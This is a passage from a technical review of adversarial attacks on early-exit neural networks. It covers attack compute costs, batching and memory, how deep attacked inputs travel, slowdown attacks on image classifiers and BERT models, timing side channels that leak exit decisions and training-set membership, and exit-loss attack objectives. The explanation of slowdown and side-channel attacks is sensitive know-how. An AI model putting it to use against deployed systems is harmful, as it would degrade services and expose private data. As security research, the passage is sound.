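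An attack that changes an image gradually can't avoid losing the early exit for a while. Suppose exit 1 predicts "horse" at 0.96 before the attack and "dog" at 0.96 after it. When the leading class changes, two classes are tied with at most 0.5 each. Neither can meet a threshold above 0.5, so the image has to go deeper into the network. A large step can skip this region, and an image that starts at a later exit may never have used exit 1. But an image may need little compute at the start and end of an attack and much more in the middle, which is one reason why the exits used by clean images are a poor guide to the compute an attack needs.

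Researchers who train networks with yes-or-no decisions inside them face the same lack of a gradient. Han and colleagues list three workarounds: using an approximate gradient, replacing the decision with a smooth random version, and learning the decision by reinforcement learning. An attacker could borrow the idea of smoothing. Let $g_i$ be a number between 0 and 1 that rises smoothly as the confidence $C_i(x)$ passes the threshold $\tau_i$, with $g_N = 1$ at the final exit. The attacker can then maximize

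$$\tilde{J}(x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i \prod_{j<i} (1 - g_j)\, J_i(x, y)$$

where $J_i$ is the loss at exit $i$. This is an average of the losses, weighted by how close the image is to stopping at each exit, and its gradient does reflect the exit choice. But it needs the losses at later exits too, so the network has to keep running past the point where it would have stopped. If every exit has a noticeable weight, the cost returns to 160 million operations per step. An attacker can learn where the image would go next only by paying for some of the layers that early exiting was supposed to skip.

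An attacker can instead ignore the rule and pick one exit in advance, which Hu and colleagues call a single attack. The loss is then smooth from one step to the next and the amount of computation is known beforehand, but the network may answer from a different exit.

### Batches

GPUs are efficient because they perform the same operation on many inputs at once. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) points out that each step of a PGD attack needs the perturbation from the step before, so the steps of one attack can't run in parallel. Attackers therefore fill the GPU with different images, but in an early-exit network those images stop at different exits.

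If the batch has to stay together, the image that needs the most layers sets the depth for all of them. In the worked example, each image has a 10% chance of reaching the last block. The chance that none of 64 images reaches it is $0.9^{64}$, or about 0.1%, assuming that the images are independent. The saving disappears quickly as the batch grows:

| Images in the batch | Chance that none needs the last block | Average saving if the batch stays together |
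|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 4 | 66% | 23% |
| 16 | 19% | 5% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 0.03% |

Liu, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX*, encountered this problem with language models, which can stop early on each token, or piece of a word, that they generate. In one test they set the exit threshold so that about half of the tokens would leave early. When they processed 64 requests together and stopped only if every token in the batch was ready, just 0.5% of tokens left early on one benchmark and 0.1% on another. Stopping when a majority of the tokens were ready produced many early exits, but it forced out tokens that were not ready and lost most of the model's accuracy.

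The usual remedy is to remove finished inputs from the batch. All 64 images go through the first block. On average, about 38 of them continue to the second, 19 to the third and 6 to the fourth. The backward pass goes through the same groups in reverse, and the next attack step starts again with all 64 images. This restores the full 50% saving in operations.

Taking inputs out of the batch when they exit early may not save time. A GPU has to load each block's weights from memory, which takes as long for 6 inputs as for 64. When loading takes most of the time, removing inputs saves very little. Liu and colleagues measured an extreme case with Llama-2-70B, a large language model. Generating a token took 25.4 milliseconds with 16 requests in the batch and 28.1 with 47, so nearly three times the work took only 10% more time. They then tested artificial exits at which 90% of tokens left after a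 quarter of the layers. A single request would ideally run 3.1 times as fast, but removing finished tokens from the batch gained at most 7%.

Attacks on image classifiers should do better than this, because a convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position in the image and so does more arithmetic for each weight it loads. Bu's timings offer some support. With semi-backward propagation, the 50-step attack on ResNet-50 took 1.41 seconds for 4 images and 36.6 seconds for 128, or about 0.35 and 0.29 seconds per image. Removing images from the batch should therefore have reduced the time almost in proportion. But Bu used ImageNet-sized images, 224 pixels wide, on a fairly modest GPU. Six CIFAR-10 images, 32 pixels wide, would leave most of a modern GPU idle.

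Operation counts predict running time only roughly, even for networks without early exits. Epoch AI estimated that most of the architectures it tested used between 30% and 75% of a GPU's theoretical speed. Han and colleagues write that dynamic networks usually run slower than expected from their operation counts, because hardware and software are mostly optimized for static networks. They consider this less of a problem on phones and similar devices, where inputs arrive one at a time and the processors are less powerful.

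Liu and colleagues' solution is to hold tokens that need the deeper layers at the exit until there are enough to process together, so the GPU loads the deep weights once for many tokens. A more elaborate version, in which requests continue from a provisional guess while they wait, made generation 2.2 times as fast in the same test where removing finished tokens had gained at most 7%.

An attacker with thousands of images could also hold those that need the fourth block until there were 64 of them, since no image depends on another. But unlike text generation in a language model, an attack runs a backward pass, so the attacker would have to keep the results from the first three blocks in memory for every waiting image.

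### Memory

The backward pass uses many of the intermediate values, or activations, that the forward pass computed, so the GPU has to store them until then. Stopping the forward pass early leaves fewer activations to store, which reduces memory use, though usually by a smaller proportion than it reduces computation.

In the standard ResNet for CIFAR-10, stopping early saves a smaller share of memory than of computation. The network has three groups of layers, and from one group to the next the number of channels doubles while the height and width of the feature maps halve. Each group takes about the same computation, but a layer in the second group produces half as many activations as one in the first, and a layer in the third produces a quarter as many. The groups therefore produce 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 of the activations. An attack that stops after a third of the computation must store about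 57% of the activations, and one that stops after two thirds must store 86%. By comparison, semi-backward propagation reduced memory by only about 5% in Bu's PGD test.

Peak memory use, rather than average use, limits the batch size. If 64 independent images each have a 10% chance of reaching the last block, more than about 14 will rarely reach it at once, so the attacker could set aside memory for that number. But the images in an attack probably aren't independent. They all start as clean photographs and take their steps together, so the network's confidence may drop on many of them at about the same step, sending them all to the later blocks. To avoid running out of memory, the attacker would need to leave room for more than 14 images.

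### Varying the depth or cutting every image at the same place

The formula for the number of operations also applies when the depth is fixed. An attacker who uses exit 2 for every image at every step needs $20 \times 80 = 1{,}600$ million operations, the same as the average in the worked example. The batch stays together, the thresholds are not used, the memory needed is known in advance, and the layers above exit 2 do not need to be loaded. In practice, this attack would probably be faster than the one that follows the exit rule.

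It also amounts to attacking a small static network, the alternative that the fourth premise rules out, and there are other ways to reduce the compute needed to attack a static network. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, removed a quarter of the neurons in some layers of a language model, computed perturbations on the reduced model, and applied them to the full one. Other methods keep the whole network. Hou and colleagues reuse results from earlier steps, and *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) predicts the input gradient without a backward pass.

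Only the computation saved by using different depths for different images can be credited to early exiting. Depth usually varies because easy images need fewer layers to classify, but that reason doesn't carry over directly to attacks. The exit rule stops where the network is confident in its prediction, whereas the attacker wants to stop where the gradient is good enough to fool the target. An image that is easy to classify at exit 1 may be hard to attack from there, particularly if the attack must also fool later layers.

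Confident early exits may also supply good gradients. To find out, an experimenter would have to compare the exit rule with a fixed exit at the same average depth. In the example, that means giving both attacks 1,600 million operations per image and counting how many of each attack's adversarial images fool the target.

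## How deep an attacked input goes before it exits

The second premise is that inputs under attack exit early. Whether they do depends on the attack, because the exit rule uses the network's confidence, regardless of whether its prediction is correct. An attacked image exits early if the network misclassifies it with high confidence, but continues to later layers if confidence stays low. Researchers have measured both outcomes, sometimes on the same network.

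### Confident errors and undecided images

Take an exit that has to choose between "horse" and "dog", and let $m$ be the score for "horse" minus the score for "dog" before softmax. The exit gives "horse" the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

With a threshold of 0.9, the image exits if $m$ is above $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ or below $-2.2$. Otherwise, it goes deeper into the network.

Suppose a clean image of a horse starts at $m = 4$, where "horse" has a probability of 0.98 (all numbers in this example are invented). A single large FGSM step lowers $m$ by 5. "Dog" is now the more likely class at this exit, but its probability is only 0.73, so the image continues to the later layers. A PGD attack takes 20 steps that each lower $m$ by 0.5. It ends at $m = -6$, where "dog" has a probability of 0.998, so the final image stops at this exit.

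The image goes deeper into the network midway through the attack than at the start or end. PGD computed its gradients at $m = 4$, $3.5$, $3$ and so on down to $-5.5$, and nine of those 20 values lie between $-2.2$ and $2.2$. If the exit is at 25% of the network's depth, and the image ran through the whole network in those nine steps, its average depth during the attack was 59%, compared with 25% for the finished image.

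Depth also depends on the threshold, which attackers can set themselves if they train their own surrogate. At a threshold of 0.6, only one of the 20 steps is too uncertain to exit early, and the average depth falls to 29%. At 0.5, every step stops at the first exit. Attackers can therefore make the second premise true by lowering the threshold, but the attack then becomes an attack on a small static network.

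### Average depth on an early-exit ResNet

Hu and colleagues reported how many multiplications their early-exit ResNet-38 used per CIFAR-10 image in four attack tests. The static version uses 79.42 million. The table gives the averages for an undefended network and for one that they adversarially trained with their strongest defence:

| Attack | Undefended (millions) | Share of static network | Adversarially trained (millions) | Share of static network |
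|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on a random mix of exit losses | 27.33 | 34% | 56.54 | 71% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 29.41 | 37% | 57.81 | 73% |
| WRM, an attack from research on distributional robustness | 50.05 | 63% | 52.38 | 66% |
| FGSM | 65.74 | 83% | 59.67 | 75% |

The results for the undefended network fit the horse example. PGD fooled the network on nearly every image, and the images exited a little over a third of the way through. FGSM took one step with the same bound of 8/255, and the network used more than twice as much computation on its images as on PGD's.

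These figures may not describe attacked images alone. Hu and colleagues define the measure as an average "over the entire testing set", which could mean clean images, attacked ones or both. It can't mean clean images alone, because the undefended network's average differs across the four tests. That network had the same clean accuracy, 92.43%, in all four, so it was presumably the same network each time and would have given the same average on clean images.

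The paper doesn't say whether clean images make up part of each average, but the numbers limit how large that part could be. Suppose a share $w$ of every average came from clean images. Their contribution would be the same in each test, so only the remaining $1 - w$ could produce differences between tests. The largest difference is $65.74 - 27.33 = 38.41$ million. Attacked images could differ by at most about 77 million, which would require every FGSM image to run through the whole network and every image in the random-mix test to leave at the first exit, after one of the network's 18 blocks. So

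$$(1 - w) \times 77 \ge 38.41, \qquad w \le 0.5$$

Attacked images therefore make up at least half of each average, and probably all or nearly all of it, because a share as low as half would require such implausible extremes.

An input leaves this ResNet early when the entropy of its prediction is below the exit's threshold. The thresholds at the six early exits are 0.32, 0.36, 0.39, 0.83, 1.12 and 1.35. A prediction split evenly between two classes, such as "horse" and "dog", has an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so the input would leave at the fourth exit, about 56% of the way through. The FGSM images got 83% of the way through on average, which is possible only if more than half of them went past that exit. If Hu and colleagues used these thresholds for the undefended network, the network was still spreading probability over three or more classes for most FGSM images at that point.

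Hu and colleagues give no average exit depth for clean images, so it is harder to say whether PGD images leave earlier than clean ones. They chose thresholds by starting from an equal share of images at each exit, which would put the average depth at about 55%. But they list only one set of thresholds for this architecture, and an undefended network is likely to be more confident than an adversarially trained one, so clean images could well have left the undefended network much earlier than 55%.

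Adversarial training removes most of the difference between attacks. On the defended network, all four averages lie between 66% and 75% of the static network's computation, and the reduction for PGD images shrinks from 63% to 27%. On an undefended MobileNetV2, PGD images used an average of 57% of the static network's computation, which is also a smaller reduction than on the undefended ResNet.

These figures measure the computation needed to classify finished images. Hu and colleagues did not record the exit at each attack step, so the 37% for PGD doesn't measure the computation needed for a PGD step.

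### How far attacks move an image

In their second experiment, Haque and Yang made adversarial examples on static networks, gave them to early-exit networks, and compared the exit each altered image used with the exit the original had used. In the white-box version, the early-exit network was the counterpart of the static network under attack. They argued that this setup is realistic because researchers have recovered static networks from the software on devices, but not the exit mechanism.

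The attacks usually added little computation, but a sizeable minority of images went considerably deeper. On CIFAR-10, 25% to 37% of the FGSM examples moved more than one exit later on MobileNet and VGG-16. On CIFAR-100, the figure was above 45%. FGSM again sent images deeper than PGD did on average.

PGD lost its advantage in the black-box version, which used surrogates trained on the target's labels. On CIFAR-10, more than 40% of PGD examples moved later by more than one exit on ResNet and VGG, compared with 35% of FGSM examples on all three networks. This is probably because PGD makes an image confidently wrong on the network that supplies the gradients, while the same image may land much closer to a boundary between classes on a different network.

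Haque and Yang conclude from the experiment that attacks on accuracy do not significantly reduce the efficiency of early-exit networks (their Finding 3). They consider a move of two or three exits minor. But in Kaya and colleagues' design, the early exits are spaced about 15% of the full computation apart, so an image that moves from the first exit to the third uses three times as much computation. That matters to an attacker who relies on early exits to save compute. The shares also leave out how many images moved to earlier exits, so they do not show the average change.

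Finding 4 is that examples with much lower output confidence reduce efficiency more, which follows from the exit rule. Finding 5, that examples made on larger models are more likely to reduce efficiency, has weaker support. Haque and Yang base it on the difference between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which they attribute to the larger networks used for CIFAR-100. But the static ResNet-56 for CIFAR-100 differs from the CIFAR-10 version only in its last layer, where 90 extra classes add 5,760 weights to a network with about 850,000. The number of classes seems a better explanation, since a network choosing among a hundred similar classes is less often confident.

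This experiment is also only indirect evidence on the second premise. The attacker computed every gradient through the whole of a static network, and only the target had early exits. An attacker who computes the loss at an early exit pushes that exit towards a confident error, so the images might exit earlier than they did here.

### Ordinary attacks on early-exit BERT

Text attacks replace words and often stop as soon as the label changes. That should leave the text just past the decision boundary, where confidence is low. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of early-exit versions of the language model BERT. Three word-substitution attacks, TextFooler, PWWS and BAE, made the model run longer, although they aimed only at a wrong answer. The study traced slowdown to confidence that rises and falls from one layer to the next.

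Coalson, Ritter and colleagues (2023), in *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown*, came to a different conclusion, writing that existing text attacks "fail to cause significant slowdown". They tested three exit rules using a measure called efficacy, which is close to 1 when most inputs leave at early exits and 0 when none do. DeeBERT stops when an exit is confident enough. PABEE stops when several exits in a row agree, and PastFuture combines the predictions made so far with estimates of later ones. These are the efficacies before and after TextFooler on four text-classification tasks:

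| Exit rule | RTE | MRPC | QNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeeBERT | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.35 → 0.32 | 0.35 → 0.33 | 0.36 → 0.40 |
| PABEE | 0.24 → 0.22 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 0.31 → 0.18 | 0.37 → 0.27 |
| PastFuture | 0.52 → 0.46 | 0.50 → 0.24 | 0.50 → 0.19 | 0.52 → 0.35 |

The conclusion holds for DeeBERT on these tasks. On QQP, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, the altered texts even exited earlier than the originals. But the conclusion is much too strong for the other two rules. PastFuture lost more than half of its efficacy on MRPC and QNLI under an attack that was not designed to slow it down.

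A rule that needs several exits to agree may be easier to disrupt, because neighbouring exits can give different answers for a text near a decision boundary. But DeeBERT ran on BERT, while PABEE and PastFuture ran on ALBERT, a related model, so the choice of model could account for some of the difference.

### Attacks that aim for late exits

A slowdown attack changes an input to make the network run longer. Coalson and colleagues designed one for text, called WAFFLE, which pushes the prediction at every early exit towards equal probabilities for all classes. With two classes, and with $p_i$ as the probability that exit $i$ gives to the correct one, their score comes to

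$$s = \sum_i \left(1 - |2p_i - 1|\right)$$

An exit contributes 1 to the score when $p_i = 0.5$, and 0 when it assigns all the probability to either class. Starting from a correct and confident prediction, both ordinary and slowdown attacks lower $p_i$ until it reaches 0.5. An ordinary attack is then meant to keep lowering $p_i$ as far as possible, towards a confident error, while a slowdown attack is meant to keep it at 0.5.

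WAFFLE reduced PABEE's efficacy on QNLI from 0.31 to 0.06, while TextFooler reduced it only to 0.18. Slowdown and misclassification often go together, because uncertain predictions are frequently wrong. WAFFLE also cut DeeBERT's accuracy on QNLI from 88% to 62%, compared with 78% under TextFooler.

The best-known slowdown attacks use the same weakness in different ways:

- ILFO, which Haque, Yang and two colleagues published in 2020, treats the network's intermediate outputs as a stand-in for the energy an input will use, and optimizes small changes to increase it. Gu and colleagues report that it restored up to 100% of the operations that adaptive networks had saved.
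- DeepSloth, from 2021, lowers the confidence of image classifiers at their early exits. It reduced efficacy by 90% to 100%, and in the white-box setting it also reduced accuracy by 75% to 99%. In one test, the early layers ran on a small device and the rest in the cloud. The attack sent 96% of CIFAR-10 images to the cloud and raised the average response time from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds.
- SAME, from 2023, attacks early-exit language models and uses the predictions at all the exits to choose its changes. It slowed models from the BERT family by up to five times. Since a text can't go further than the last layer, a text slowed that much must originally have left within about the first fifth of the computation.

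These attacks save the least compute when generating gradients. A loss that covers every exit requires a run through the whole network at every step, so early exits save nothing. Running the network only until the input exits would save compute at first, but less over time, since each successful step sends the input deeper.

Gu and colleagues' September 2026 survey covers slowdown attacks that work without access to the weights, use the same change on any input, or poison the training data. One recent attack, GateDrain, targets systems that answer an input on the device when the model is confident and otherwise send it to a larger model in the cloud. With changes of at most 8/255, it raised the share sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%. Hu and colleagues used the same bound for PGD, so changes this small can cause either confident errors or uncertainty on nearly every input, depending on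 the loss.

Defences have had mixed results. In the BERT study that Gu and colleagues describe, adversarial training lowered the average exit layer under attack from 11.49 to between 6.1 and 6.4, but it also reduced accuracy on clean text by roughly 8 to 18 percentage points. Coalson and colleagues found adversarial training ineffective against WAFFLE. A filter applied during JPEG compression restored early exits on more than 85% of inputs attacked with DeepSloth. All 12 preprocessing defences tested against GateDrain failed once the attacker took them into account.

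### Exit depth as a timing signal

An input that exits early usually gets a faster answer, so response time can reveal something about the network's confidence even when the network returns only a label. This is useful to an attacker who has no access to the weights and so can't compute gradients.

In *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference*, Biton, Misra and colleagues (2023) showed that timing can improve such an attack. They tested this on YOLOv3, which is an object detector rather than an early-exit network. YOLOv3 proposes many overlapping boxes and then filters out the duplicates, which takes longer when there are more boxes. A more confident detector produces more boxes. On 280 photographs, an attack that used both timing and labels hid objects with smaller changes than a version that used only labels. They could also detect the link between running time and the number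 of boxes over a network connection. They suggested early-exit networks as a subject for future work.

An attacker can also use hardware timing to learn whether a network exited early. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) exploited a power-saving feature of recent Intel server processors, which switch off a matrix-multiplication unit when it is idle and take measurably longer to use it again. A program that timed its own operations on the same processor core could tell with 99.72% accuracy, over 20,000 trials, whether a small six-layer image classifier had stopped early. The early and full paths took about the same time overall, so total running time would not have clearly distinguished them.

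Kalyanapu and colleagues used exit decisions to attack privacy. Networks tend to be more confident on their training data, so an early exit suggests that an input was part of it. On a 24-layer early-exit transformer, they identified with 81% accuracy whether an input came from the training data.

Neither group used exit timing to make a network misclassify an input. Gu and colleagues discuss an attack that crafts adversarial examples from processing time alone, but it relies on the link between a network's active units and its running time, not on early exits. It appears that no one has tested whether exit timing would help in the same way.

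## Attacks that use the loss at one or several exits

An attacker can raise the loss at one, several or all exits, and this choice determines how much of the network each attack step has to run. Most attacks designed for early-exit networks include the final exit, so each step runs the whole network and the early exits save no computation.

### What the attacker can maximize

Hu and colleagues distinguish an attack's objective, the quantity the attacker tries to maximize, from the algorithm used to maximize it. FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM are algorithms, and each works with many objectives. Naming the algorithm is usually enough to identify an attack on a static network, but on an early-exit network "PGD" could mean many different attacks, because the attacker can use the loss at any one exit or at several. Haque and Yang say they attacked their early-exit surrogates with FGSM and PGD, but they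 don't state which exit's loss they maximized.

Let $J_i(x, y)$ be the loss at exit $i$ of $N$, and let $B(x)$ be the set of images within the bound $\epsilon$ of the original image $x$. A single attack raises the loss at one exit and ignores the others:

$$x_i^{adv} = \arg\max_{x' \in B(x)} J_i(x', y)$$

There are $N$ single attacks, one for each exit. The one on the final exit is the same as an ordinary attack on a static network with the same weights.

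The average attack maximizes the mean loss of all the exits, in the hope of finding an example that works whichever exit answers:

$$x_{avg}^{adv} = \arg\max_{x' \in B(x)} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} J_j(x', y)$$

Even when an attack weights the loss at every exit equally, the exits it already fools can influence its next step more than the others. Suppose each exit chooses between two classes and gives the correct one a probability of $p$. Its loss is $-\ln p$, which changes at a rate of $1 - p$ as the gap between the two scores changes. The rate is 0.95 at an exit the attack already fools, with $p = 0.05$, and 0.05 at an exit where it has made no progress, with $p = 0.95$. If a pixel change shifts the scores equally at both exits, the first has 19 times as much influence on the step, although the attacker has little left to gain there.

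The max-average attack avoids mixing gradients. The attacker solves all $N$ single attacks, measures the loss of each resulting example at every exit, and keeps the example with the highest average:

$$x_{max}^{adv} = x_{i^*}^{adv}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} J_j(x_i^{adv}, y)$$

A high average loss doesn't always mean that many exits are wrong. These invented losses are for a network with three exits and two classes, where an exit is wrong if its loss is above $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$:

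| Exit attacked | Loss at exit 1 | Loss at exit 2 | Loss at exit 3 | Average | Exits fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 2 |

The max-average attack keeps the example made at exit 1, because its loss at that exit is so high, and discards the example that fools the whole network. Xu and colleagues also warn that averaging the loss over all exits may not identify the best single attack.

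Hu and colleagues added a random attack to test their defence against mixtures of losses that it had not met in training. It multiplies each exit's loss by a random weight $c_j$, drawn from a uniform distribution by default:

$$x_{rdm}^{adv} = \arg\max_{x' \in B(x)} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j J_j(x', y)$$

In the partial attack of Xu and colleagues, the attacker picks any non-empty set $E$ of exits and maximizes their mean loss:

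$$x_{E}^{adv} = \arg\max_{x' \in B(x)} \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{i \in E} J_i(x', y)$$

A partial attack targets any non-empty set of exits, so a network with $N$ exits has $2^N - 1$ possible partial attacks. That is 15 for a network with four exits and 127 for Hu and colleagues' ResNet-38, which has seven. Single attacks are partial attacks on one exit, and the average attack is the partial attack on all exits.

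### How much of the network each attack runs

A single attack with $T$ steps at exit $i$ takes as much compute as $T\,d(i)$ full runs, where $d(i)$ is the depth of exit $i$ and each run is a forward and a backward pass.

Because the exits share layers, the average attack takes $T$ full runs rather than $NT$. One forward pass produces all the losses. The backward pass starts at the final exit and adds each earlier exit's gradient when it reaches the layer where that exit branches off. A partial attack works the same way, except that neither pass needs to go beyond the deepest exit in the set.

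For the max-average attack, the attacker pays for every single attack and then for $N$ forward passes to compare the results. The last column below is for 20 steps on a network with exits at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its depth:

| Attack | Full runs for $T$ steps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single, at exit $i$ | $T\,d(i)$ | 5, 10, 15 or 20 |
| Partial, on the set $E$ | $T\,d(\text{deepest exit in } E)$ | 5, 10, 15 or 20 |
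| Average | $T$ | 20 |
| Random | $T$ | 20 |
| Max-average | $T \sum_i d(i) + N/2$ | 52 |

Early exits therefore save computation only in single and partial attacks that stay at shallow exits. Of the 15 possible sets of exits in the example, eight include the final exit, four go as deep as exit 3, two go as deep as exit 2, and one contains only exit 1. An attacker who picked a set at random would on average run 82% of the network at each step. Adding shallower exits to an attack takes almost no extra computation, so an attack on exits 1, 2 and 3 needs hardly more than an attack on exit 3 alone.

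Trying all 15 sets of exits on an image takes 245 full runs, and each additional exit roughly doubles the number of sets. Xu and colleagues therefore tried every set on only 640 images and used the results to choose sets for the full test.

They also timed the attacks on a ResNet-18 with four exits, using one RTX A6000 GPU. With 20-step PGD, the max-average attack took 13.5 milliseconds per image, and partial attacks on the chosen sets took 3.9. The ratio is 3.5, compared with 2.6 in the example above if the partial attack includes the final exit. Running the whole network for each single attack would push the ratio towards four. But the number of passes can't fully explain the timings. Going from 20 to 100 steps should make both kinds of attack take five times as long, but the max-average attack took 8.4 times as long and the partial attacks only 3.6 times.

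### The Early Attack

Haque and Yang's Early Attack tries to change the label at every early exit while leaving the final exit's label as it was. They argue that such examples would get past detectors that check only the final output, and would make the early exits useless.

Let $p$ be the class that the final exit predicts for the original image, and let $y_j^i$ be the probability that exit $i$ gives to class $j$. The loss to be minimized has two terms:

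$$L_1 = -\sum_{j \ne p} \max(y_p^N - y_j^N, 0), \qquad L_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} y_p^i$$

Lowering $L_1$ increases the lead of class $p$ at the final exit, while lowering $L_2$ reduces the probability of $p$ at the early exits. The total loss is $L = \alpha L_1 + L_2$, where $\alpha$ sets how much the attack protects the final label.

The effect of $\alpha$ depends on the number of classes $K$. While $p$ is the leading class at the final exit, every term in $L_1$ is positive, and because the probabilities add up to one, the sum simplifies to

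$$L_1 = 1 - K y_p^N$$

The same $\alpha$ therefore protects the final label ten times as strongly on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. Haque and Yang tried six values between 0.001 and 40 and reported the best result for each network. Their printed formula for $L_2$ includes the final exit, although their description exempts it. If their code followed the formula, the two terms would oppose each other at the final exit, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ on CIFAR-10 they would cancel out.

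The attack also has to produce valid pixel values, between 0 and 1, and keep the change $\delta$ small. It does the first by replacing the image with a new variable $w$:

$$x' = \frac{\tanh(w) + 1}{2}$$

The tanh function maps any number to between $-1$ and 1, so every $w$ gives a valid pixel value. For example, 0 becomes 0.5 and 2 becomes about 0.98. An optimizer can then change $w$ freely without clipping. To keep the change small, the attack minimizes $\|\delta\| + cL$ with $c = 50$.

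This penalty discourages large changes but, unlike the bound $\epsilon$ in PGD, does not forbid them. The published algorithm also starts from a random $w$, so the first image is noise. The optimizer has to move it towards the photograph, but the algorithm stops at the first image that meets the goal. Haque and Yang don't report the size of the changes, so it is unclear how visible they were.

These are the success rates, in percent, with the best $\alpha$ for each network:

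| Dataset | VGG-16 | MobileNet | ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35 | 11 | 81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 86 | 97 | 96 |

PGD and FGSM succeeded on at most 2% of images, but they are weak baselines here because their loss had no term to preserve the final label.

Haque and Yang attribute the differences to how much the final exit depends on the earlier ones. On MobileNet, only two layers separate the last two exits, and in the failed attempts both kept the original label. The exits in ResNet-56 are further apart, which makes it easier to change one prediction without the other. On VGG-16, the final label sometimes changed along with all the others, and sometimes the last few early exits stayed correct.

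Spacing is a reasonable explanation for the CIFAR-10 results, but it doesn't explain why the success rate on MobileNet rose from 11% to 97% on CIFAR-100. Haque and Yang attribute the increase to the larger final layer CIFAR-100 requires, which they think makes the final exit less dependent on earlier layers. Alternatively, exits that classify images into a hundred similar classes may disagree more often even on clean images, which would leave the attacker with fewer labels to change. Haque and Yang also conclude that adding more exits would make a network more resistant, but they did not test the same network with different numbers of exits.

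The examples rarely achieved both goals on another network. Examples made on VGG-16 preserved MobileNet's final label on 85% of CIFAR-10 images, but fooled an average of only 0.73 early exits on those images. On CIFAR-100, examples made on MobileNet changed ResNet-56's final label 62% of the time.

The Early Attack doesn't help an attacker who wants to fool static networks using less compute. Every step runs the whole network because the attack needs the final exit's output, and a successful example leaves the final label unchanged. Because the attack can sometimes change every early label without changing the final one, success at the early exits does not guarantee success at the final exit.

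### Exits that the attacker adds

An attacker can also add exits to a static network. Researchers who do this usually call it attacking latent features, the outputs of a network's middle layers. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) reported that these layers remain vulnerable after adversarial training and introduced an attack on them that did about as well as PGD.

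Yu, Gao and Xu (2021) developed a stronger version called LAFEAT in *Piercing Through Adversarial Defenses with Latent Features*. The attacker freezes the target's weights and trains a small classifier on the output of each residual block, one of the repeated groups of layers in a ResNet. These classifiers are designed much like Kaya and colleagues' early exits.

The attack then uses one of these classifiers together with the final output. Let $z_N$ and $z_l$ be the scores before softmax at the final output and at the classifier on block $l$. Let $\sigma_N$ and $\sigma_l$ be the amounts by which the correct class leads its closest rival in each. LAFEAT combines the scores as

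$$z = \beta \frac{z_N}{\sigma_N} + (1 - \beta) \frac{z_l}{\sigma_l}$$

and follows the gradient of the loss computed from $z$. Unlike the average attack, it mixes scores rather than losses. Dividing by $\sigma$ sets both leads to 1, which prevents the tiny gradients that a very confident network would otherwise produce.

Once the added classifier is wrong, LAFEAT sets $\beta = 1$ and uses only the final output until that classifier is right again. The average attack, by contrast, keeps attacking an exit it has already fooled. LAFEAT also uses momentum and steadily shrinking steps, and it tries several values of $\beta$. Its strongest versions repeat the attack with each wrong class as a target.

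Yu and colleagues compared LAFEAT with AutoAttack, a combination of attacks that researchers often use to test defences, on 24 defended networks (20 on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100). Robust accuracy was lower under LAFEAT on every network, by less than 0.2 percentage points on 16 of them and by about 2.3 points at most. On a network defended with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, robust accuracy was 55.50% under 100-step PGD, 53.08% under AutoAttack and 52.98% under LAFEAT.

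The middle layers contributed little of this strength, judging by a test on an adversarially trained WideResNet, a ResNet with more channels per layer. Its robust accuracy was 47.06% under 100-step PGD, 41.21% under LAFEAT without the added classifier, and 41.05% under LAFEAT with it. The classifier accounted for only 0.16 points of the roughly 6-point difference between PGD and the full LAFEAT attack, and the rest came from LAFEAT's other techniques and its larger number of attempts.

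LAFEAT runs the whole network at every step because it needs the final output. For each of six values of $\beta$, the version in the comparison takes up to 100 steps without a target class and up to 100 more for each of the nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10. That makes $100 \times 6 \times 10 = 6{,}000$ forward passes in the worst case, compared with 8,300 for AutoAttack and 100 for plain PGD. The added classifiers increase the computation by at most 0.008%. Yu and colleagues report that LAFEAT often finds an adversarial example in far fewer steps than PGD, but using the early exits does not make each step faster.

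The same researchers published a later version, LAFIT, in 2023. Xu and colleagues tested it on three early-exit networks with four ways of choosing the attacked exits. In all 12 combinations, robust accuracy was higher under LAFIT than under 100-step PGD. For example, when both attacks targeted the final exit of a ResNet-18 whose output always came from its third exit, robust accuracy was 62.6% under LAFIT and 54.1% under PGD. Xu and colleagues suspect that using a fixed middle exit weakens LAFIT. Its stopping rule could also contribute. LAFEAT stops as soon as the final output is wrong, and if LAFIT does the same, it may return an image that the third exit still classifies correctly.

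Yu and colleagues also tested a simpler attack whose steps could be faster. It is a single attack on an exit that the attacker has built, using PGD to maximize only the loss of that added classifier. They report that examples made at early layers often fooled the final output of seven defended networks. However, PGD already made the defences of at least six of these networks look much stronger than they were. For instance, the network defended with feature scattering kept 69.0% accuracy under PGD but only 36.6% under AutoAttack. The result may not hold for networks with sounder defences.

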